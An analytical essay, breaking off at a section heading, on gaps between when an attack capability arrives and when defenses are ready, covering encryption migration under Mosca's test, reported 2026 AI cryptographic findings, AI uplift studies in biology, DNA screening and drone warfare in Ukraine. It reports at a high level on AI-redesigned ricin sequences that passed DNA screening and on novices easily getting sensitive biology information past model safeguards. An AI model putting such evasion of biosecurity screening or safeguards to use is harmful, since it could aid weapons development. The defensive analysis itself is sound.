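Most defenses only have to be in place before attackers can strike. Encryption has to be in place much earlier, because an eavesdropper can record a scrambled message today and read it years later, once somebody works out how to break the code. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, discussed this problem, for which he had proposed a simple test two years earlier. The test uses three lengths of time:

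- x, the years the data must stay secret;
- y, the years it takes to replace the encryption;
- z, the years until attackers can break the old encryption.

If x + y > z, attackers who recorded the data will be able to read some of it while it is still supposed to be secret.

Michele Mosca, who co-founded a quantum computing institute at the University of Waterloo, was mainly worried about quantum computers. A large enough one could break the encryption that most websites have relied on. But z is the time until any advance breaks the encryption, including better mathematics.

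Suppose a clinic must keep patient records secret for 7 years, needs 5 years to replace its encryption, and has 10 years until attackers can break the old encryption. The last records sent under the old encryption, in year 5, must stay secret until year 12. Attackers can read them from year 10, so they are exposed for 7 + 5 − 10 = 2 years. Records sent before year 3 are safe because their 7 years end before year 10. Records sent between years 3 and 5 are exposed for one year on average if the clinic sends them at a steady rate.

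New encryption can't protect copies that attackers already hold, so the clinic's losses begin with recordings made in year 3, seven years before the attack exists. Its deadline is therefore z − x, or 3 years from now. Because the work takes 5 years, the clinic should have started 2 years ago. Subtracting the 10-year adaptation buffer from the 5-year defense lead time would miss this problem and wrongly suggest that the clinic will finish 5 years early.

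The deadline also differs by type of data. A password that changes every year passes the test, since 1 + 5 is less than 10. Data that must stay secret for 25 years fails even if the clinic replaces its encryption today, because attackers may already have recorded it. The two years in the example are an upper limit, since attackers have to intercept and store a message before they can decrypt it.

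The ordinary subtraction mostly works for digital signatures, which prove who sent a file. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts it, so a recording made years earlier doesn't help an attacker. Equipment with a signature check built into its hardware is an exception. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, warns that such checks may be hard to update during a device's working life. For these devices, remaining life replaces x. A device with a 7-year life that the clinic buys in year 4 will still be running in year 11, a year after attackers can forge its software updates.

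### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Within one week in late 2026, AI companies disclosed findings about the old encryption and its intended replacement. At first, outsiders could not tell which findings the official warnings referred to. The two sets of findings affect Mosca's calculation differently.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that unreleased Claude models had found. Lattice cryptography is a leading kind of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Lattice schemes rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra internal structure, which makes the standards efficient but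 may give attackers more to exploit.

The main result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. If n is the size of each structured piece, the number of steps grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n, far slower than exponential growth, where adding a fixed amount to n doubles the work. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, points out that ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and gain security by using more pieces. At that size, the new attack takes vastly more computation than attacks that cryptographers already considered impractical. Breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 steps.

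CIRG still expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It advised organizations to continue switching to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. Anthropic reported no better attacks that use ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its standards. British officials also saw no threat to post-quantum cryptography in these results (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

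In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that each company, working independently and testing models it had not released, had recently discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses leave the post-quantum standards untouched and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

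| | Lattice results | Undisclosed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography concerned | New post-quantum standards, in theory | Some older methods now in use |
| Does the attack need a quantum computer? | Yes | Not public |
| Details | Published November 30 | Withheld |
| Possible effect on the calculation | Longer y, if organizations have to replace their encryption twice | Shorter z |

Building systems so that their algorithms can be swapped quickly could reduce y substantially. An organization that takes 5 years to adopt a new standard, and another 5 to replace it after someone breaks it, has a y of 10. If it can swap algorithms within a year, y is 6. CIRG recommends such designs, along with hybrids that combine two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

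Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a new signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No working product was affected. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that AI codebreaking could hardly have come at a better time, because the world is now choosing replacements for its current schemes. A flaw in a candidate is easy to fix before millions of devices depend on it. Green's argument assumes that AI doesn't undermine all the candidates, and new schemes can't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

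### Was there a contradiction in the warnings?

On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said the same day that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also told businesses to hurry.

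The two official messages are compatible under Mosca's test. If secrets must last 10 years and the switch takes 5, the switch is already urgent when an attack is 12 years away. The NSA also said that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later, so delay does harm even if nobody can yet carry out the attack.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre backed the American advice. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse expected the discovery to remain a matter for national security agencies and did not expect criminals to exploit it. The agency kept its timetable, under which the most important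 systems must switch by the end of 2030.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, and have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Both companies know what they found, so their hurry is some evidence that the findings are serious. But British officials, who had also received a classified briefing, kept their 2030 date. The companies and the officials may agree about z and still set different dates, because a technology company that controls its own servers can switch quickly, while a national timetable has to be feasible for organizations that depend on outside suppliers.

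### What outsiders cannot calculate

While the algorithms remain secret, nobody outside a small circle can estimate z. A mathematical weakness may make an attack practical, or it may reduce the work required but leave the attack impossible. Whitehouse would not say whether the threat involves quantum computers. If it does, z depends on when engineers build a large enough machine; otherwise, z may depend mainly on how soon another AI model finds the same mathematics.

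That second date is also hard to judge. The companies made their discoveries separately, but they have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, a third laboratory could probably find it too. If they found different ones, there are probably more to find. The discovery dates are secret, so outsiders can't tell how far apart they were or how much of the adaptation buffer has already passed.

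Organizations can't estimate y precisely either, because they don't know which of their systems are affected. In its guidance, the NSA listed several widely used cryptographic methods for operators to find and remove, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies. But the NSA didn't say that anyone had weakened those methods, and it already excluded them from its most sensitive networks. Matishak and Martin note that it suggested longer keys for RSA, an older and very common method, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch. That advice would be odd if the findings broke RSA at those lengths, but it is weak evidence for an estimate.

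An organization can still calculate how long the old encryption must hold for its plans to be safe. Suppose its data must stay secret for 10 years. If it switches by mid-2027, as Anthropic and OpenAI intend to, the old encryption has to hold until mid-2037. If it switches at the end of 2030, the old encryption has to hold until the end of 2040. A June 2026 executive order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, so the old encryption on their slowest systems would have to hold until 2045. Managers can then judge whether it is likely to last that long.

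Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 percent of British internet traffic. That figure doesn't measure the share of secrets still at risk, because a video stream uses far more traffic than a medical record, and the systems slowest to switch may hold some of the most sensitive data.

### When the dates are uncertain

In 2016 Mosca put odds on z, giving quantum computing a one-in-seven chance of breaking basic public-key tools by 2026 and a 50 percent chance by 2031, according to TechCentral.ie's *Why quantum computing has the cybersecurity world white-knuckled* (2016). No one had publicly broken them this way by early December 2026, which was the likelier outcome on his odds. Someone who still accepted the rest of his forecast would now put the chance of a break by 2031 at (50 − 14.3) / (100 − 14.3), or about 42 percent. With odds for z, Mosca's test gives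 a probability of being late instead of a yes or no.

The same is true of any window of vulnerability. Take an invented case in which defenders expect an adaptation buffer of 6 months and a lead time of 12. Neither figure is certain. The buffer has a standard deviation of 2 months, meaning that it has about a two-thirds chance of falling within 2 months of its average, and the lead time has a standard deviation of 4. If both follow the usual bell-shaped curve and are independent, the difference between them follows one too:

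average gap = 12 − 6 = 6 months

standard deviation of the gap = √(2² + 4²) = 4.47 months

A window opens whenever the gap is above zero. Zero is 6 / 4.47 = 1.34 standard deviations below the average gap, so the chance of a window is the share of a bell curve above that point, about 91 percent.

To find the expected length, one averages over all the possible gaps, counting every negative gap as zero. For a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s, the result is:

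expected length = m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and φ is the curve's height at that point. The example gives 6 × 0.910 + 4.47 × 0.162, or about 6.2 months.

Now suppose the buffer and the lead time have the same average, so that the defense is forecast to arrive on time. With the same spreads, the chance of a window is 50 percent, and its expected length is 1.8 months across all cases and 3.6 months when the defense is late. Early finishes don't offset late ones, because a defense that arrives 3 months early in one case can't undo an attack in another case where it arrives 3 months late. To cut the chance of a window to 5 percent, defenders would have to plan to finish about 7.4 months before they expect the attack.

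The two dates may also be linked. AI that helps attackers sooner may also help defenders write fixes sooner, so that the buffer and lead time shrink together (a positive correlation). Or AI may find so many flaws that it helps attackers early but overwhelms the people who write the fixes, so that the buffer shrinks and the lead time grows (a negative correlation). The table shows the effect of a moderately strong correlation in either direction.

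| Average forecast | Correlation | Chance of a window | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months late | +0.5 | 96% | 6.1 months |
| 6 months late | 0 | 91% | 6.2 months |
| 6 months late | −0.5 | 87% | 6.3 months |
| On time | +0.5 | 50% | 1.4 months |
| On time | 0 | 50% | 1.8 months |
| On time | −0.5 | 50% | 2.1 months |

The correlation between the arrival dates of the capability and the defense matters most when the two dates are forecast to be close. If the defense is forecast to arrive on time, the expected window is 50% longer with a negative correlation than with a positive one. If the defense is forecast to arrive 6 months late, the correlation barely changes the expected length of the window.

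Bell curves also leave out sudden events, which can increase the expected length of a window much more than the chance of one. Suppose the buffer and lead time both average 12 months, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone steals the model on the first day, which cuts the buffer to zero. The chance of a window rises only from 50 to 55 percent, but its expected length rises from 1.8 months to 2.8, because a theft leaves defenders exposed for about a year.

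### From months to harm

A six-month window may cause little harm if few attackers use it or most targets are already safe. To estimate the harm, one can add up the months:

expected harm = sum over all months of (attacks that month × share of targets exposed × damage per attack on an exposed target)

In the invented example below, attacks become more common while defenders gradually fix their systems. Each attack on an exposed target does $1 million of damage on average, counting the attacks that fail.

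| Month | Attacks | Share exposed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | $4.5 million |
| 2 | 10 | 75% | $7.5 million |
| 3 | 15 | 60% | $9 million |
| 4 | 20 | 45% | $9 million |
| 5 | 25 | 30% | $7.5 million |
| 6 | 30 | 15% | $4.5 million |
| Total | 105 | | $42 million |

The middle months are the worst, because attackers are already active and many targets are still vulnerable. Speeding up repairs in months 3 and 4 therefore prevents more harm than the same improvement in month 6.

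The total assumes that attackers choose targets at random, but many will scan the internet for systems that are still vulnerable. If every attack hits a vulnerable system, the harm is $105 million, and fixing systems reduces it only once attackers start to run out of easy victims. The true figure may lie between that amount and the total. The calculation must also change for recorded messages, because the damage depends on how many messages attackers stored and how sensitive the contents still are when attackers can read them.

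Delays can also be correlated across targets. Suppose each of ten hospitals has a 10 percent chance of fixing its scanners too late. The chance that all ten are late is one in ten billion if their delays are independent, but one in ten if they all wait for the same vendor. A region can send patients elsewhere when one hospital closes its emergency department, but not when ten do. The damage per hospital therefore rises with the number affected, so the shared vendor raises the expected harm even though an average of one hospital is late in both cases.

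Rare disasters can account for most of the expected loss from a window. If a window has a 99 percent chance of costing $10 million and a 1 percent chance of costing $10 billion, the expected loss is about $110 million, more than ten times the typical outcome. Doubling the chance of disaster from 1 to 2 percent almost doubles the expected loss, to $210 million, yet hardly anyone could use past data to tell those two probabilities apart. A good estimate would therefore give the expected loss for both.

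### When is early preparation worth the cost?

The calculation leads to a rule. Defenders should prepare early if:

cost of preparing early < expected loss without it − expected loss with it

Suppose a hospital group can pay to shorten its lead time by 3 months, and each month the window is open costs it $7 million, the monthly average in the table above. The benefit depends on how late the group expects to be. The figures below use the same spreads as before.

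| Forecast before speeding up | Expected window before | Expected window after | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months late | 6.2 months | 3.7 months | $17.6 million |
| On time | 1.8 months | 0.7 months | $7.8 million |
| 3 months early | 0.7 months | 0.2 months | $3.4 million |

If the work costs $5 million, the group should pay for it when the forecast is "on time", although a manager who read the forecast literally would see no need. If the forecast already includes a 3-month margin, the same work costs more than it saves, so under the rule the group should not pay for it.

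These figures assume that the attack capability will arrive eventually. If it might not, the expected savings are smaller. Suppose preparation costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of losses if the threat is real. Preparing is worthwhile only if the chance of a real threat is above 10 / 30, or one in three. Preparing for a false alarm wastes $10 million, while failing to prepare for a real threat forgoes a net saving of $20 million. If preparation would instead prevent a $1 billion disaster, a chance above 1 percent is enough. Anyone can abuse this rule to justify almost any budget by pairing a huge loss with an invented probability. The probability therefore needs supporting evidence, and other uses of the money should be assessed the same way.

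Defenders can sometimes study a threat before deciding whether to prepare for it. In the $30 million example, suppose the chance that the threat is real is 30 percent, slightly too low to justify the $10 million cost of preparing. A $500,000 study could show whether the threat is real, but the delay would reduce the losses that preparation can prevent to $20 million. Doing the study and preparing only if the threat is real would gain 0.3 × ($20 million − $10 million) − $0.5 million, or $2.5 million on average, while preparing at once would lose $1 million on average. If most of the damage happened during the delay, the study would no longer be worthwhile.

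For encryption, the inexpensive early step is to inventory which algorithms an organization uses and where. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's six-step list begins with an inventory. An inventory lets the organization estimate y instead of guessing, and remains useful even if the undisclosed weaknesses prove minor.

The rule also helps explain why organizations might switch early without knowing what the companies found. Quantum computers will force them to replace the old encryption anyway, so the only downside to count is the extra expense and risk of doing it sooner, which can still be considerable. Hurried engineers may cause outages, and an organization that installs a new scheme in hardware may have to replace the hardware if the scheme later fails. But the NSA warns that equipment bought now without post-quantum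 protection may also have to be replaced later. The case for switching early is therefore strongest for long-lived secrets and new purchases, and weakest for data that will be worthless within a year.

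## Why might the gap last longer in biology?

A software company can copy a finished patch to millions of computers at almost no cost. A vaccine maker has to manufacture every dose, and regulators want evidence that the vaccine is safe and effective before healthy people receive it. Little of this can start until doctors notice an outbreak and laboratories identify its cause.

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best recent benchmark, because companies developed them faster than any earlier vaccine for a new disease.

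| Stage | What happened with COVID-19 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the outbreak | First known patients fell ill in early December 2019; China reported a cluster on December 31 | About 4 weeks |
| Identify the agent | Scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020 | 11 days |
| Develop and test a vaccine | First large trial reported results on November 9 | About 10 months |
| Authorize it | Britain did so on December 2 | About 3 weeks |
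| Make and distribute it | A year later, over half the world's people had received a dose, but fewer than one in ten in low-income countries | More than a year |

Designing the vaccines took little of this time. Moderna gave its vaccine to a first volunteer about nine weeks after the genome came out. Most of the next eight months went to trials, in which researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease before they could compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. AI may speed up design, but it can't shorten that wait much. Some viruses still have no vaccine, including HIV, even though researchers have been looking for one for four decades.

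The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from genome to authorization. If it had taken 100, it would have been ready on April 20, 2020, when countries had already reported more than 2 million cases. Even then, factories would only have been able to start mass production, and most people would still have been months away from a dose.

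Preparation can shorten the early stages. In February 2025 Uganda began testing a vaccine against Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, four days after declaring an outbreak, because experimental doses already existed. It is harder to have doses ready for a pathogen nobody expected.

IPPS's *Fifth Implementation Report*, the latest assessment from the secretariat that tracks the mission, covers 2025. Countries adopted a World Health Organization agreement on pandemics that year. But governments cut health and research budgets sharply, and the United States closed major programs, which disrupted work on tests, treatments and vaccines. The cuts exposed how much the mission depends on a few funders. The defense lead time may therefore be getting longer just as AI shortens the adaptation buffer.

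### How much AI helps

How much AI shortens the buffer depends on its uplift, or how much it adds to what people can already do. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones.

Three studies compared novices using AI and the internet with novices using the internet alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology questions and computer exercises. AISI asked non-experts to write plans for a virology experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

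| Study | Who took part | Task | Result with AI, against internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of questions and computer exercises | 4.16 times as accurate |
| AISI | Non-experts | Written laboratory plans | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished all three, against 6.6% |

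When odds rise by a factor of 4.7, probability rises by a smaller factor. If 20 percent of people with only the internet wrote a feasible plan, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, or a probability of 54 percent, so AI would make success 2.7 times as likely.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the AI models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants weren't using the models' full abilities. Only ten of the 57 participants answered the written questions. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

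Hong and colleagues recruited mostly undergraduates and gave them a stocked laboratory. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, but nobody taught them how to do the laboratory tasks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through almost every procedure. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

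So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is a fair conclusion about the models of mid-2025.

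Most of the evidence on newer models comes from their developers and from written tasks. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's tests, reports that people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors in their virology plans, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete plan. People using the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, one fewer than with Opus 4.6, so a difference of that size may be chance.

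Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons that could kill on a catastrophic scale. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1, released in 2026, as having crossed the lower threshold, but judges that it has not crossed the higher one. Biology experts who tested the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. They found its original ideas weak. Some of its mistakes would take considerable expertise to catch, so they should hinder novices the most.

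Anthropic was less reassuring about groups with money and staff, judging in June 2026 that the earlier Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help them. Users could remove any safeguards from an open-weight model of similar ability. If open models stay several months behind in biology, as they do in hacking, Anthropic's safeguards can delay such a group by about that long.

Open-weight developers also face the question of how much a new model adds to the ones people can already download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's new model helped novices plan better than Kimi K3 did. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. A developer who always compares a new model with the previous one could find only a small increase in uplift each time, even as the total uplift compared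 with using the internet alone became large.

### Do the tests predict real attacks?

Skeptics of the written tests point to tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. A novice with a correct plan can still contaminate samples.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques within weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse require only the basic skills. In the laboratory trial, far more novices than expected learned to grow cells, which supports the claim that basic techniques can be learned quickly. But about 94 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, which shows that basic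 skills are far from enough to produce a finished result.

Some of those failures had little to do with manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI models. In the DNA task, people had to make several choices on a computer before starting the physical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21 percent) succeeded. But on their last attempt, only 29 were using choices that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate was 41 percent.

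The models in the trial often gave bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift. However, the 41 percent figure may overstate the others' chances, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

Laboratory tests can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chances of success. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. Their participants also didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a real attacker could take longer than the study's eight weeks, use a better model and have some training. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more did better. Hong and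 colleagues found no link between model use and success at growing cells. AISI has published too little about its studies to explain the difference.

The best evidence is about novices, who may not be the most dangerous users. Chan and colleagues note that an organized group can pool skills and equipment, and an insider can pass checks that would stop a stranger. States may gain relatively little from AI; the Soviet Union built its hidden program without it. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that all five worrying cases of biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists. Such cases are hard to judge because work on a treatment and work on a weapon can start with the same questions.

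Practical obstacles therefore still provide some protection against novices once a model can write a good plan, but they may provide almost none against a trained team that already has a laboratory.

### A gap in DNA screening

One biological gap has already been discovered, repaired and published. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from companies, many of which screen each order for sequences that could be dangerous. This is a natural point to check because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule.

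The screening software relied heavily on resemblance to known hazards. AI programs for protein design can rewrite a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function, so a harmful protein might no longer resemble any known hazard. In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, used AI to generate altered versions of the toxin ricin on a computer. The Tech (2025) reports that they tested the sequences with four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed the screening.

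Horvitz's group had prepared a paper for a workshop that month. Greg McKelvey, who led biosecurity work at the White House's National Security Council, met them there and advised them that they probably shouldn't distribute it. The researchers worked confidentially with the companies to measure the weakness and fix it. In a larger test, thousands of altered sequences got through, according to Microsoft's page on *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The companies then updated their software. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, two years after the discovery. The researchers left out some data and code, which are available only to people vetted by an outside organization.

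After the repair, the software caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, Donlon reports on the engineering site GlobalSpec. "Most dangerous" means that a computer predicted the altered protein would probably still work. The researchers didn't make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed sequences would be harmful.

Attackers who read the paper in 2025 learned about a weakness that the participating companies had already largely repaired. Firefox users had less protection in 2026, when fixes became public before the updates that contained them. But delaying publication of the DNA weakness helped only to the extent that nobody else found it, and a skilled attacker could have done so at any time in those two years because the design programs were open source.

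The repair was also unusually easy for biology because the defense was software, a few organizations supplied it, and they could update it without a clinical trial. The next problem may be harder to fix. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that screening programs look for known proteins of concern, and that predicting the harm of newly invented ones remains a major challenge.

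Updating screening software doesn't help at companies that don't use it. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Esvelt found it easy to identify suppliers outside the industry's screening group that presumably did not check orders. If nine suppliers in ten screened perfectly, 90 percent of dangerous orders placed at random would fail, but a determined buyer would look for the tenth supplier. Raising the detection rate from 97 to 99 percent at suppliers that already screen would hardly matter to that buyer. Screening also has to cover the benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA, since their users don't need a supplier.

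### Defenses that work against unknown pathogens

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who co-founded SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biosecurity, doubts that vaccines could arrive in time after a deliberate release. An attacker could start outbreaks in several airports at once, or use more than one virus. His alternative has three parts:

- **Delay** the spread of dangerous knowledge and materials, through limits on research that identifies pandemic viruses, liability for catastrophic accidents, and DNA screening at every supplier.
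- **Detect** any spreading pathogen by sequencing all the genetic material in routine samples, such as wastewater, and looking for anything that is growing exponentially.
- **Defend** people with comfortable, reliable respirators for essential workers, stronger supply chains, and cleaner indoor air, including ceiling lamps whose ultraviolet light kills germs.

The second and third parts don't require anyone to know the pathogen in advance, so a government can distribute respirators and install lamps during the adaptation buffer, before an outbreak begins. Most of the lead time for a new vaccine comes after that point.

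Broad monitoring gives officials more time to respond to a fast-growing outbreak. If infections double every week, 100 cases become about 2 million in 100 days. An alarm three weeks earlier lets officials act when there are one-eighth as many cases. The alarm helps only if they do act, and frequent false alarms may lead them to ignore real ones.

Protective equipment and clean air can also shrink an outbreak together when each is imperfect. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If respirators block half of the transmission and cleaner air blocks half of what remains, each person infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 others, and the outbreak shrinks. The real effects would be uneven, since people take respirators off at home and lamps only help where they are installed. Neither does much against a disease that spreads through food or insects.

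Esvelt puts the price at a tiny fraction of existing defense budgets. But health departments would compete for the same money, and the comparison doesn't show whether they should spend it this way. Some of the technology also needed more proof when he wrote. He described the ultraviolet light as apparently harmless to people and said that better respirators "must be proven to work reliably".

Maintaining protective equipment may be a bigger problem than buying it. The United States distributed most of the N95 respirators in its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. Stored equipment is easy to cut from a budget. Ventilation and air cleaning systems may be better maintained because people benefit from them every winter, though someone still has to replace the filters and lamps.

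The threat is also uncertain. In 2022 Esvelt wrote that nobody yet knew of a virus that would credibly cause a new pandemic, but he expected tens of thousands of people to be able to start one within a decade. He cites Aum Shinrikyo as evidence that somebody might want to. The Japanese cult had a trained virologist and tried to develop biological weapons in the 1990s. Its history also gives reason for skepticism, because its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone and it turned to nerve gas.

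Respirators and clean air are easier to justify than defenses that are useful only against an attack, because they also protect against natural pandemics. In a hypothetical example, a government buys respirators for 10 million essential workers at $300 each, and they last ten years. This costs $300 million a year, or $600 million if storage and maintenance double it. If the respirators would prevent $100 billion of losses in a severe pandemic, they are worth the higher cost when the chance of one is above 0.6 percent a year. The 1918 flu and COVID-19, two severe pandemics in about a century, suggest a chance of roughly 2 percent a year from natural causes alone.

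That argument doesn't extend to the limits Esvelt's plan would place on the search for pandemic viruses. These limits might slow the preparation of vaccines against natural outbreaks, so the case for them depends much more on how likely a deliberate attack is.

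## Could AI open such gaps between armed forces?

Soldiers in Ukraine sometimes counter a new weapon within weeks by changing a camera or some software, while a navy that needs a new submarine can wait more than ten years. AI has already helped attackers in Ukraine get past radio jamming, once a main defense against drones. Nobody has shown publicly that AI can find a country's hidden nuclear weapons, but if it could, a new defense would probably take much longer to develop than one against drones.

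### Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

The most common weapon at the front is a small drone that carries explosives. Its pilot watches video from its camera and steers by radio, so both armies use jammers to drown out the signal. In March 2024 a Ukrainian radio expert documented Russian drones that trailed a thin fiber-optic cable and had no radio link to jam. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army drawing on 38 interviews, reports that Ukrainians copied the idea within a week.

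Large-scale use took much longer. One of Molloy's interviewees said his company built a cable drone in 2022, when 500 meters of cable cost $1,000, but that cable production lines grew only in 2024 and 2025. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that by September 2026 cable drones made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. Soldiers still have no simple way to stop them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, lists shotguns, physical barriers, radar and acoustic sensors among the countermeasures.

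Ukraine answered another Russian tactic faster. In October 2025, Russian vehicles began advancing in thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian units switched many drones to thermal cameras, which detect heat. An article from CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. The cameras may not fully explain the drop, since Russia also suffered 35,000 casualties that month. The article cites an analyst's estimate that each side develops new drones and defenses in cycles of two weeks to three months.

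A defense against a larger weapon took more than two years to mature. Russia uses long-range Shahed drones to hit cities and power stations. Ukraine's cheapest defense is the interceptor, a small drone that hunts other drones. A Ukrainian unit first destroyed a fixed-wing drone this way in February 2024. *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukraine was stopping about 95 percent of propeller-driven Shaheds by May 2026. Russia then switched to jet-powered models that could outrun the interceptors.

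| Date in 2026 | Type of drone | Share Ukraine stopped |
|---|---|---|
| May | Propeller-driven | about 95% |
| September | Jet-powered | about 55% |
| Late October | Jet-powered, some units only | around 80% |
| Early December | Jet-powered | 80% |
| Early December | Propeller-driven | 95–100% |

*Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (Euronews, 2026) gives the October figure, and *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives the September and December figures. All of these figures come from Ukrainian officials or units, who have reason to report success.

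In May, Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones, so a 95 percent interception rate would have let about 375 through. Molloy gives a rate of 92 percent for that month, which would have let about 600 through. In September, Russia launched only 2,730 jet-powered drones, but about 1,230 got through, more than double either estimate for May.

Ukraine's commander at the time, Oleksandr Syrskyi, warned on June 4 that Russia planned to make half of its strike drones jet-powered. In July, Russia launched five times as many jet-powered drones as in June. If June 4 is the foresight date, the adaptation buffer was about a month. Six months after the warning, Ukraine was still failing to intercept 20 percent, which Syrskyi's successor, Mykhailo Drapatyi, called "a bloody awful situation". By his standard, the window had been open for about five months. Ukraine's F-16 fighters were making 40 percent of the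 interceptions, and Drapatyi said missiles for them were hard to get, so Ukraine may struggle to maintain even its 80 percent interception rate.

### How a defense reaches most units

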